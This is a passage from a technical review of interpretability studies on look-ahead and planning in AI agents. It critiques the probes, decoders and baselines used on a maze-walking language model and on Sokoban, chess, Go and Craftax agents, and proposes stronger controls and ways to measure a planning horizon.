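The agent receives the whole grid as rows of symbols, with "#" for a wall, "A" for the agent and "G" for the target, which the paper calls the goal. Each cell is exactly one token, the unit of text that a language model processes. The grids measure from 7×7 to 15×15 and range from empty rooms to dense mazes. At each step the model reads the current grid, reasons briefly in writing and answers with up, down, left or right. The next prompt shows the updated grid, with no record of earlier moves.

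When part of the grid was hidden, the model backtracked needlessly and walked into dead ends it had already seen, as did GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. Arghal and colleagues therefore made the whole grid visible. With this change, 97.3% of the original model's moves lay on a shortest route in the 7×7 grids and 78.7% in the 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference.

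### Reading the map

The map probe takes activations from the last three tokens before the model starts to reason, together with the row and column of one cell. It predicts whether that cell is the agent, the target, a wall, open floor or padding. The padding class lets one probe handle grids of every size. Running the probe on every cell produces a map of the grid as the activations represent it. The main results use activations from a middle layer.

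A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units identified between 69% and 75% of cells correctly, depending on grid size. The poster by Arghal and colleagues shows that the linear probe reached the usually quoted 39% only on the 15×15 grids and scored between 20% and 32% on the others. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

This doesn't follow, because the linear probe could not have drawn a correct map however the model stored it. Its score for class $k$ has the form

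$$l_k = w_k \cdot g + a_k x + b_k y + c_k$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $x$ and $y$ are the cell's coordinates. The activations add the same amount to a class's score at every cell of a grid. As a result, the cells assigned to any one class always form a single convex block, with no holes or dents. The outer wall of a grid is a ring, so a linear probe that labels all four corners "wall" must label everything between them "wall" too. It would fail on an empty room. A nonlinear probe can combine the coordinates with the activations, in effect looking up a different part of the activations for each cell. Its advantage shows that the task needs such a lookup, and says little about how the model stores the answer.

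*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by giving a linear probe separate weights for every cell. It used the same language model on 5×5 grids, where the agent discovers obstacles as it goes and the prompt lists the cells it has seen. The probe correctly labelled 96% of cells as free, blocked or not yet seen, compared with about 61% for always guessing the most common label at each position. The grids were smaller and the prompts different, so the result doesn't show how the model stores a 15×15 maze. But it makes the linear probe's form a likely reason for much of the gap.

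The nonlinear probe locates the agent and the target only roughly. The table gives its recall and precision for each as percentages. "Exact" is the percentage of cases in which the cell with the highest probability is the true one.

| Grid | Agent: recall | Agent: precision | Agent: exact | Target: recall | Target: precision | Target: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 100 | 20 | 83 | 99 | 30 | 80 |
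| 9×9 | 99 | 13 | 45 | 93 | 18 | 52 |
| 11×11 | 85 | 21 | 42 | 83 | 15 | 37 |
| 13×13 | 71 | 18 | 27 | 94 | 9 | 40 |
| 15×15 | 72 | 12 | 40 | 87 | 7 | 20 |

On a 15×15 grid, a recall of 87% with a precision of 7% means that the probe labels about 12 cells as the target. The guesses cluster in the right area, since the most probable cell is on average less than two steps from the true one. Some of the extra labels probably come from how the probe was trained. Arghal and colleagues repeated the rare classes until they were as common as the largest one, which tends to make a probe predict "agent" or "target" too often.

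The prompt states where the target is. Decoding the target's rough position at the end of the prompt therefore shows that the model has carried this information forward from the text of the grid, but not that it stores the target separately from the route.

The map is harder to decode after the model has reasoned. On 11×11 grids, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and recall for the target fell from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model moves from representing its surroundings to choosing an action. The model may not have lost any information, however, because it can still read the grid in the prompt.

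### Decoding ten moves at once

To look for a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations at the first step. They used 3,000 trajectories for training, 600 for validation and 300 for testing. They took activations from an early, a middle and a late layer, both just before the model began to reason and just before it gave its answer.

The decoder is a small transformer with ten slots, one for each future move. Every slot reads the same activations and predicts its move without access to the other slots' predictions. A decoder that predicted one move at a time could base later predictions on earlier ones. After predicting "right, right", for example, it might predict another "right" just because routes tend to run straight. Predicting all ten moves at once removes this source of accuracy, though a strong enough decoder could still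 compute a route from the decoded positions.

The score is the share of trajectories in which the first $N$ moves are all correct, and the baseline is random guessing among four moves, which succeeds with probability $0.25^N$. A decoder with two layers did best:

| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 66.5 | 25 |
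| 5 | 7.3 | lower | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5.0 | lower | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.8 | lower | 0.006 |

The activations after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, and the ones before reasoning gave better predictions from five moves on. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from longer plans to the next action. The better predictions of short sequences after reasoning are unsurprising, because the model has usually settled on a move by then. The result for longer sequences rests on few cases, since 3.8% of 300 test trajectories is at most eleven, and the average route was only about five moves long. Elsewhere the same researchers report 54% after reasoning and 40% before it for the first move, with the activations before reasoning already ahead at four moves, by 13% to 9%. Both sets of figures show a crossover, but at different lengths, so its position is uncertain.

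Random guessing is also a very weak baseline. Suppose a decoder gets the first move right 41.5% of the time and then repeats it, and suppose the agent keeps its direction at 65% of steps, a figure invented for this example. The decoder would get all five moves right in $0.415 \times 0.65^4$, or about 7.4%, of trajectories, which matches the real decoder without any knowledge of a plan. A baseline that repeats the first move, or heads straight for the target, would have been much more informative.

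Arghal and colleagues argue that their decoder wasn't solving the maze itself, because a four-layer decoder did no better overall than the two-layer one. This supports their argument somewhat, but larger networks often do worse when trained on only 3,000 examples.

The model starts afresh from a new prompt at every step, so nothing it computed at the first step can reach the fifth. Even in a perfectly decoded sequence, only the first move could come directly from the plan. The rest would be predictions of what the model will decide later. The same is true of MuZero, which searches again after every real move.

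### Mistakes and the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's moves with the shortest routes on its decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on the conditions. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the target.

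But the agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map, at 86.9% on average. On 7×7 grids, only 2.7% of moves were mistakes. The decoded map made about half of these look correct, or 1.3% of all moves, but it also made roughly 8.5% of all moves look wrong when they were right. On 15×15 grids the two effects were about equal, at around 13% of moves each. A map with random errors would also make some mistakes look correct, since two of the four moves are often optimal when the target lies diagonally across open floor. Without a comparison against such maps, it is hard to interpret the 57.9%.

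The researchers then allowed for the blur by accepting any of the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for the agent and the target. The agent's moves now fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. Accepting more positions was bound to improve the fit, because each extra position gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

Luo and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in their 5×5 grids. They trained a linear probe to predict how many steps would remain to the target after each of the four possible moves, given the obstacles seen so far. GPT-OSS-20B chose a suboptimal move in 37.7% of positions, and in almost all of these the probe ranked the best move first. In that setting, the model chose badly even though its activations contained the information it needed to choose correctly. The tasks differ enough that each explanation could be right for its own task,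 but the contrast is a reason not to attribute an agent's errors to a faulty map just because a probe can decode one.

### A key with no door

In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch a key first, which made the key a subgoal. The agent succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. These moves made up only about 3% of the total, and in open space about half of all moves would bring the agent closer to a key by chance. In a third kind of maze, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the target in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without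 the key.

The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because it was trained on so much text about games. The prompt may be a simpler explanation. It explains how keys and doors work and emphasizes that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, so a model that applies these instructions slightly too broadly would also head for the key when there is no door. Removing that passage from the prompt in those cases would help distinguish the two explanations.

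These results all concern behaviour. The study did not probe for the key as a subgoal, and the map probe has no class for keys or doors. Arghal and colleagues have released activations from the mazes with doors, but their released probes cover only the contents of cells, the distance to the target and the sequence of moves. It is still unknown whether the model represents "fetch the key" before its first move, and whether it represents the useless key in the same way.

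### Attempts to change the agent's move

The only interventions in the study were preliminary ones on the ordinary mazes. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the target and required different moves. They copied activations from one run into the other. In the 456 runs where they copied activations at a single layer, the agent's move never changed, whether the activations were from the text of the grid or from the tokens they had used for probing.

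Patching all the layers together did change the move, but by their main account only at the tokens of the grid or at the token just before the answer. Patching the grid tokens amounts to showing the model a different grid, and patching the token before the answer comes close to giving it a different answer. That account does not include the tokens before reasoning, where the probes had found the best map and the longer plans. If that holds up, the model can do without whatever the probes read there. In their more detailed account, they report only that patching all layers always worked, so the point needs a fuller test. For now, the decoded moves predict what the agent will do, but nobody has shown that they influence its choice, as a plan would.

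Luo and colleagues had more success with interventions on the same model. They compared prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and learned how the activations change when the decoded distances change. Adding such changes to the activations raised the agent's success from 58 to 64 out of 100 mazes. The gain is small, and some of it may come from a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's top-ranked move. Interventions along the probe's own directions had weak and inconsistent effects.

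The most relevant intervention on subgoals comes from programming. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a different language model a list of two to four subtasks to write in code. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs identify the next subtask a few tokens before the model starts on it. Copying those outputs into the model while it wrote a program in another language made it write the same operation there about 87% of the time. They also found that the model seems to reread the list as it works instead of carrying the subgoal forward, which would fit the maze agent's weaker map after reasoning. However, the prompt listed the subtasks in order, while an agent in a maze has to work out from the grid whether it needs the key.

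## Controls that separate look-ahead from predictable futures

A decoder can beat random guessing on a maze agent's next five moves just because the agent tends to keep walking in the same direction. Every study that decodes future moves has some version of this problem. In a game like Sokoban, where the agent sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance, the board may already determine the agent's moves for the rest of the level.

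### Why the activations add no new information

After training, the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues always took its highest-rated action. Its choice depends only on the current board $S$ and on the memory $M$ that it carries over from earlier steps. The choice and the board together fix the next board, which helps fix the next choice, and so on to the end of the level. Any label $F$ about the agent's future is therefore a function of $S$ and $M$, and so are the activations $h$:

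$$F = \Phi(S, M), \qquad h = g(S, M)$$

Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, written $H$, and measures information by how much it reduces entropy. Someone who has $S$ and $M$, and can compute without limit, has no uncertainty left about $F$ for the activations to remove:

$$I(F; h \mid S, M) = H(F \mid S, M) - H(F \mid S, M, h) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

This holds for an agent that plans brilliantly and for one that follows a crude rule.

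A recurrent agent's memory complicates the comparison with the board. Suppose two routes are equally good and the agent settled on one of them two steps ago. That choice may be decodable from the activations but not from the current board, so a probe on the activations can outperform any baseline probe that receives only the current board. This advantage disappears at the first step of a level, when the memory is blank, so scoring the probes only on first steps would be a cleaner test.

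In the maze study of Arghal and colleagues, the language model wrote out its reasoning with some randomness, so the prompt didn't determine its moves. The activations before reasoning depend only on the prompt, so they can't contain any information beyond it. The activations after reasoning also depend on the text the model wrote, so they can contain information about its next move that isn't in the prompt.

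### Usable information

The activations can still make the future easier to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the Shannon information in the original, because unlimited computation could break the code, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. They conclude that computation can create usable information, even though it can't create Shannon information.

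To make this exact, they fix a set $V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about $F$ after seeing an input $x$ is the average error of the best predictor in the set:

$$H_V(F \mid x) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](F)\right]$$

Here $f[x](F)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true label. The usable information in $x$ is the drop in uncertainty compared with having no input:

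$$I_V(x \to F) = H_V(F \mid \varnothing) - H_V(F \mid x)$$

A baseline probe on the raw board then has a clear purpose. It estimates how much more usable the future is in the activations than on the board:

$$I_V(h \to F) - I_V(S \to F) = H_V(F \mid S) - H_V(F \mid h)$$

If $V$ contains every possible predictor, this difference can't be positive for an agent without memory. A positive result therefore depends on which predictors the researchers allowed in $V$. It shows that the network has computed something that these predictors could not. That computation may be planning, or it may be as simple as passing information about a wall across the board.

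Researchers can also give the predictor the board in both cases and add the activations in only one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls the gain from adding the activations usable conditional information. Chung and colleagues in effect measured this gain for their four Sokoban agents, because their predictors always received the board and the current action. This design is better when the activations have lost some detail of the board, because the predictor can still get that detail from the board.

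### Two boxes in an invented level

Suppose a level has two boxes. The first is in a corridor one square wide, with the agent beside it. In half of the boards, the agent is on the left and will push the box right. In the other half, it is on the right and will push the box left. The second box is in an open area with two passages to its target, one starting on the right and the other above. A wall closes the right-hand passage four squares away in half of the boards, and the upper passage in the other half. The agent pushes this box towards the open passage.

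Each box has two equally likely labels, so the uncertainty without any input is one bit. If a linear probe on the activations at a box's square gives the correct direction a probability of 95%, the remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.95$, or about 0.07 bits. The table shows the usable information, in bits, for linear probes trained on each box separately.

| Input to the probe | Corridor box | Box with two passages |
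|---|---|---|
| Contents of the box's square | 0 | 0 |
| 3×3 patch of the board | 1 | 0 |
| Whole board | 1 | 1 |
| Activations at the box's square | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When the baseline is a probe on one square, the activations look like equally strong evidence of look-ahead for both boxes. A probe on the 3×3 patch can get the answer for the corridor box from the agent's position, so that box no longer counts as evidence. The other box stops counting when the baseline is a linear probe on the whole board, which only has to check one square for a wall.

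That last rule works only because the wall is always in one of two places. In real levels, the positions of the boxes, targets and passages vary. A linear probe on the whole board adds up a separate contribution from each square, so unlike a nonlinear probe, it can't make a wall count only when the wall lies between a certain box and its target.

### Stronger probes on the board

The usual control applies the same kind of probe to the raw observation. This was a very weak baseline for the one-square probes of Bush and colleagues. A square has only seven possible contents, so the baseline probe could give at most seven different answers, and it had to give the same answer for every box that was not on a target. It also had only 35 weights, while the probe on the activations had 160. It was therefore almost certain to score low, even if the future was easy to predict.

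The baseline probes on larger patches, up to 7×7, were a fairer test, but they were still linear. They rule out simple local rules and sums of clues from different squares, but not a rule that traces the walls between a box and a target.

A convolutional network trained on the whole board would be a much harder baseline to beat. Chung and colleagues used one, followed by a transformer, and MuZero's search still more than doubled the predictor's accuracy. So a simple rule that such a predictor could learn from the board can't explain MuZero's result. The gain was much smaller for the recurrent Sokoban agent.

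A strong predictor also needs enough data. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimates of usable information. For typical sets of predictors, the bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more complex sets. A large network trained on a few thousand boards may do badly only for lack of data, which would make the activations look better than they are. Chung and colleagues varied the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples. If the advantage of the activations fades as the training set grows, the activations mainly offer a more convenient description of the board.

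No baseline of this kind can completely settle whether the agent plans. A large enough predictor could learn to imitate the agent, including any planning it does, and would then perform as well as the probe on the activations. The probe's failure to beat such a predictor is therefore no evidence against planning.

### When the baseline does just as well

A project with a small agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, shows how hard a tie is to interpret. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. It earned rewards for many achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which takes wood. The researchers hoped to find the agent's current goal in its activations and replace it with another.

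The researchers trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation. What the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the best next task obvious. The researchers also tried to steer the agent towards other goals using the probes' vectors, but this failed. They concluded that the agent does not linearly represent these goals.

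The tie alone doesn't justify that conclusion. If the observation already gives the answer, probes on the activations and on the observation will both score highly whether or not the agent represents a goal. The failed steering is better evidence, though steering could also fail because the layer or strength was wrong, or because the agent stores its goals in a form that a linear probe misses.

The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new task. They interpreted these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, not as long-range reasoning that could be applied to any goal.

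### Leaving out the easy positions

A better test for the Craftax agent would use moments when several next tasks are equally reasonable. More generally, researchers can exclude positions where a simple model predicts the future correctly.

Jenner and colleagues did this in chess by discarding the puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. Their results therefore can't come from rules that the weak network applies successfully, but they could still come from more complicated patterns that only the strong network has learned, which is p.b.'s objection. The filter also checks only the weak network's moves, and a probe might find more in its activations. Its middle layers might favour the winning move even when its final output doesn't, as happens in the strong network's "forgotten" puzzles. Training the same bilinear probe on the weak network's activations would show how much of the 92%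 accuracy requires the strong network.

In Sokoban, researchers could train a convolutional network on the board as a baseline, keep the squares it predicts incorrectly, and compare the probes on those squares. A baseline will always do badly on examples selected because it failed on them, so researchers should use one baseline to select the examples and a separately trained one to compare with the probe.

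### Untrained networks and agents that do not plan

Even a network with random weights mixes information from different squares, and a probe may be able to use this mixture. In chess, probes on an untrained copy of the network correctly predicted the third move's landing square 15% of the time. Guessing evenly among 64 squares would succeed 1.6% of the time, so some of the future is predictable without anything the network has learned. Training accounts for the rise from 15% to 92%, but it teaches a network many things besides look-ahead, such as which pieces are under attack, and these also make future moves easier to predict.

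A trained agent that doesn't plan would control for such general knowledge. IMPALA serves as this control in the study by Chung and colleagues. Its activations made its moves moderately easier to predict, as the recurrent agent's activations did for that agent's moves.

The IMPALA control agent may have had the beginnings of a plan. Chung and colleagues classed it as non-planning because agents of this type lack a world model and usually do badly on planning tasks. But IMPALA is a training algorithm, and Bush and colleagues used it to train their Sokoban agents. One of these was a convolutional network without memory, broadly like the control agent, and they could decode box routes from it and steer it. However, they trained it ten times as long as Chung and colleagues trained theirs, so the two agents may differ a great deal.

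The labels also differ between agents because they come from each agent's own future, and a weak agent that wanders may be harder or easier to predict than a strong one. Researchers could instead show both agents the boards that the strong agent visited and train a probe on each agent's activations to predict what the strong agent did next. If the weak agent's activations predicted those moves nearly as well, the strong agent's probe scores would be little evidence of planning.

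### Random labels and selectivity

A probe with many weights may succeed by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a language model called ELMo, first to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and then on made-up labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as

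$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe on parts of speech | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is no better on the real labels and memorises far more, which is a reason for caution about Arghal and colleagues' map probe, which has 1,024 hidden units. Bilinear probes can memorise too. Hewitt and Liang trained one to link each word to another word in its sentence, and it scored 89.0% on the real links and 82.4% on links that followed a random rule for each word. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe has the same bilinear form.

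A game has no vocabulary, so researchers have to decide what the random labels should depend on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar choice for probes that predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched. Activations from early positions in the reasoning worked more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control gave every position its own random label. Another shuffled the real labels among examples from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this second control.

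Both controls would suit Sokoban. A probe could learn that boxes never leave corners, or that they rarely move left from the second column, without reading any plan. Shuffling the labels among boards, separately for each square, would preserve these tendencies but break the link between each label and its board. The gap between the real and shuffled scores would measure what the probe learns beyond what is typical of each square.

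*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity as a measure. A probing method that seemed the least able to learn tasks by itself in other tests scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model's activations also identify the word, so they contain some information about labels that depend only on the word.

A bigger limitation for planning is that selectivity guards against memorisation but not against futures that a simple rule can predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a linear probe on the raw board, using only the 3×3 patch around the invented corridor box and no activations, would also be highly selective, because it would predict the real pushes perfectly and fail on shuffled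 ones.

### Boards that differ only far away

A more direct test, based on the box with two passages, would use pairs of boards that are identical around a box but differ at a distance, so that the agent pushes the box in different directions. Researchers would run the probe on both boards and count the pair as correct only if the probe gets both right. Any rule that uses only the box's surroundings must give the same answer for both boards, so it scores 0%. Random guessing between the two directions scores 25%.

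Each pair also needs a decoy, a third board in which the distant wall is moved to where it blocks neither passage. The local surroundings stay the same, and the agent should treat the board as if the wall were absent. A probe whose output changes whenever anything moves on the far side of the board would fail this control.

Haoxing Du found a signal in a Go network that responds to a distant stone whether or not there is a ladder for the stone to break. Without decoys, researchers could mistake a signal like this for a judgement of the whole position.

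In Sokoban, the closest experiment to a paired test is one in which Bush and colleagues added or removed a wall during a level. But these boards are not independent pairs, because the agent still had its old route in memory, and there were only ten examples. Their corridor levels would be easy to adapt for a paired test. Every current version has a box and a target at the far end, so pushing the near box onto its target is always a mistake. Moving the far box and its target outside the corridor would make the same push a good one without changing anything near the agent.

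Jenner and colleagues already have thousands of suitable pairs in chess, because they made an altered version of each board for patching. They could also check whether the probe stops predicting the original third move on altered boards where that move no longer works.

Paired boards still can't exclude every fixed rule. The rule "push up if the right-hand passage contains a wall" passes the test without any planning. The more the layouts vary, the more complicated such a rule has to become, until applying it amounts to tracing the routes.

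### What interventions add

The controls so far all test whether the future was hard to predict, whereas interventions test whether the agent uses the information the probe decodes. The results can differ. For example, the push of the corridor box is entirely predictable from the board, but the agent may well represent it and rely on it. Steering would then work, even though the probe had decoded only what could be predicted from the board.

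An agent looks ahead if it uses predictions of its future moves to choose its current one, even if those predictions come from a rule of thumb. The most relevant interventions therefore change a later part of the route and check which move the agent makes now, as Bush and colleagues did at the corridor entrance.

Probes and steering cannot show how the network arrived at the future it represents. For the Sokoban network, the best evidence that it does more than follow a fixed rule comes from its weights, which extend a route square by square and retract it from dead ends.

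The studies use different controls, and one often includes a control that another lacks. Chung and colleagues have the strongest baseline but run no interventions, while Bush and colleagues run interventions but use only linear baselines.

| Study | Controls | Missing controls that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | linear probes on patches of the raw board; walls added and removed; steering compared with random vectors | a nonlinear predictor on the whole board; paired boards with decoys |
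| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Sokoban | regression on board features alone; erasing and editing channels | a stronger predictor on the board |
| Chung and colleagues, Sokoban | a strong predictor on the board and current action; an agent classed as non-planning | the same labels for every agent; interventions |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | an untrained network; removal of easy puzzles; patching with altered boards | a strong predictor on the board; the same probe on the weak network; random labels |
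| Haoxing Du, Go | paired boards; patching; a position with the ladder removed | decoys for many positions; labels for the moves of the ladder |
| Tomlin and colleagues, Go | linear probes on the raw board; ordinary words as labels | interventions |
| Arghal and colleagues, text mazes | random guessing for future moves; preliminary patching | a decoder that receives only the grid; a rule that repeats the first move |
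| Craftax project | linear probes on the raw observation; steering | situations with several reasonable next tasks |

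## Measuring how far ahead an agent plans

Measuring how far ahead an agent plans also takes a baseline, and a separate one for every distance. Suppose researchers train one probe for each number of steps $k$ to predict what the agent will do $k$ steps from now. If $s_h(k)$ is the score of the probe on the activations and $s_b(k)$ is the score of the baseline probe, the horizon curve is the gap between them. The planning horizon $K$ is the largest $k$ at which the gap exceeds the noise:

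$$\Delta(k) = s_h(k) - s_b(k), \qquad K = \max\{k : \Delta(k) > \varepsilon_k\}$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the margin of error at distance $k$. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for an agent that chooses among four moves.

| Steps ahead | Probe on activations | Baseline probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| 5 | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| 10 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 20 | 62 | 54 | 8 |
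| 40 | 63 | 62 | 1 |

With a margin of 3 points throughout, the horizon is 20 steps. Judged by raw scores alone, it would seem to be at least 40, since random guessing is right only 25% of the time and the probe scores slightly higher at 40 steps than at 20.

### Why the curve can mislead

Probe scores can rise with distance because some distant events are easier to predict than nearer ones. A solved Sokoban level always ends with a push onto a target, so a probe can narrow down the last push more easily than one in the middle of a route. In chess, Cruz found that the fourth move, a reply by the opponent, was harder to decode than the fifth, which was the player's own. Scores can therefore fall and then rise as distance grows, which a single number for the planning horizon doesn't show.

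The sample of episodes also changes with distance. Only an episode that lasts at least 40 more steps has an action 40 steps ahead, so short and easy levels drop out. In Sokoban, the agent has already made some of the remaining levels unsolvable, and it may walk about in them until time runs out. Researchers can keep the sample constant by scoring every distance on the same long episodes, but the result then applies only to long episodes.

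Forced moves lengthen the measured horizon without any extra planning. Once a box enters a corridor ten squares long, the next pushes all go in the same direction. If the activations encode that the box will enter the corridor, a probe can predict all ten pushes, but a baseline probe without this information can't. The measured horizon is then ten steps, even though the agent has made only one decision. Counting only the steps at which several moves are reasonable would correct for this.

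A stronger probe can work out the rest of a more complicated route from its beginning. Using an equally strong baseline probe doesn't fully correct for this, because the baseline still lacks the beginning of the route. Horizons from probes of different strengths are therefore hard to compare.

A larger test set can also lengthen the measured horizon. An accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 5.7 points with 300 independent test positions and about 0.6 points with 30,000, so a gap of 2 points would count as planning only in the larger test. Requiring a minimum gap as well, such as 5 points, makes the result depend less on the size of the test.

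### Getting five actions right in a row

The choice of score matters as well. In the experiment by Chung and colleagues, MuZero's search raised the share of cases in which a predictor got all five future actions right from 40% to 87%. If the errors were independent and equally likely at each step, the accuracy per action would be the fifth root of these figures:

$$0.40^{1/5} \approx 0.83, \qquad 0.87^{1/5} \approx 0.97$$

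The 47-point gap shrinks to 14 points. On the same assumption, the gap for ten actions in a row would be 60 points (76% against 16%). The advantage would seem to grow with distance even though it was the same at every step.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a predictor that picks the wrong route may get every action on it wrong. If every failed sequence were wrong at all five steps, 40% accuracy on whole sequences would also mean 40% per action. If every failed sequence contained only one error, it would mean 88%. The average accuracy per action could therefore lie anywhere from 40% to 88% without the search, and from 87% to 97% with it. Separate scores for each step would show where the advantage starts to fade. The maze-walking language model's apparent shift from longer plans to the next move after reasoning also rests on scores for whole sequences, so it has the same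 weakness.

### Distant pushes in Sokoban

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* measures how well each path channel predicts movements a given number of steps ahead. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a square where the movement happens has a higher activation than one where it doesn't. Short-term channels score well up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels from there to the end of the episode. The next-action channels score close to 1, but only for the next action.

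A high score at 40 steps shows that the plan covers distant pushes, but not that it specifies when they will happen. Suppose the agent will push a box in a straight line off 6 of the board's 64 squares, and a channel is equally active at all 6. Exactly one of those squares is where the push $k$ steps from now will take place. Its activation is higher than at 58 of the other 63 squares and tied with 5, and a tie counts as half, so the score is

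$$\frac{58 + 2.5}{63} \approx 0.96$$

The score is the same for every push on the route, near or distant, even though the channel contains no information about time.

The real channels cover different ranges. To check this in four more networks, the researchers labelled the channels automatically. They counted a channel as long-term if it scored above 0.95 for movements 10 to 50 steps ahead and scored higher at 50 steps than at one. Each network had two to five long-term channels and 26 to 31 short-term ones. Because the definition requires a higher score at 50 steps, this result shows only that every network has channels that meet the definition.

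These curves also lack a baseline. Even a simple rule can rank walls and corners as places a box will never leave, which would put the baseline above 0.5 at every distance. Without that comparison, we can't use the scores to calculate a planning horizon as the formula defines it.

The main labels in the probe study by Bush and colleagues don't record when moves happen, so even a macro F1 of 0.93 doesn't by itself show how far ahead the agent plans. Researchers could measure this by noting when each push happened and computing recall separately for each number of steps ahead. They couldn't break down precision the same way, because a predicted push that never happens isn't any number of steps ahead.

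Bush and colleagues' probes for timed actions give a horizon curve from one to ten steps, but they beat the baseline only slightly at every step. By that measure the agent hardly plans, yet the maps of routes often show a complete solution. A probe for timed actions must predict which of several decoded paths the agent will take first, which the maps don't specify.

The horizon also depends on how long the network has been computing. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, longer corridors took more thinking steps, and the decoded path extended backward from the far end during those steps. This is fairly direct evidence that extra ticks deepen the plan. The general rise in probe scores over 15 extra ticks is weaker evidence, because corrections to nearby squares could also explain it.

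Routes grew at a broadly similar speed in the network that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examined. On a 20×20 level, they reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. On a 40×40 level, they faded after 10 to 15 squares. A route of 12 squares can take many more than 12 steps, because the agent also has to walk round the box whenever the route turns.

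### The fifth and seventh moves in chess

Cruz extended the chess experiments from the third move to the fifth and seventh, which are the player's third and fourth turns. For the seventh move, Cruz used about 2,200 puzzles with solutions at least that long. On puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that moved first and every later move lands on a new square, the probe's accuracy fell from the third move to the fifth and again to the seventh. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still higher than that of a probe on an untrained network. All three scores come from this type of puzzle, so a change of sample can't explain the decline.

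The small advantage at the seventh move is less convincing evidence of planning. An untrained network is a weak baseline, and chess puzzles contain many checks and captures that leave the opponent little choice, so a probe that could read the first few moves might guess some of the later ones. Testing a predictor that is given the board and the first three moves would show how much of the seventh-move score comes from such guessing.

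Cruz also patched the landing squares of the later moves to see whether they affected the first move. The fifth move's square had a strong effect when the player made a second sacrifice on the third move and then moved elsewhere on the fifth, but a barely noticeable one when the fifth move captured a piece that the opponent had just moved to a new square. The third move had shown the same pattern in shorter puzzles, so Cruz suggested that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths. In the puzzles with a second sacrifice, attention head L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's landing square to the first move's.

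Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect in most types of puzzle. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The effect varied between tactics, which suggests that the limit is not fixed. It may be shorter in ordinary positions, which the puzzle filters exclude.

### Where a foraging agent will be

The longest range in these studies comes from an agent in ForageWorld, a survival game that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built on top of Craftax for *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. The agent sees only 9×11 squares of a 96×96 arena, where it has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. It has no world model, and its memory is a recurrent layer with 512 activations. The researchers trained it both to survive and to output its position relative to its starting point.

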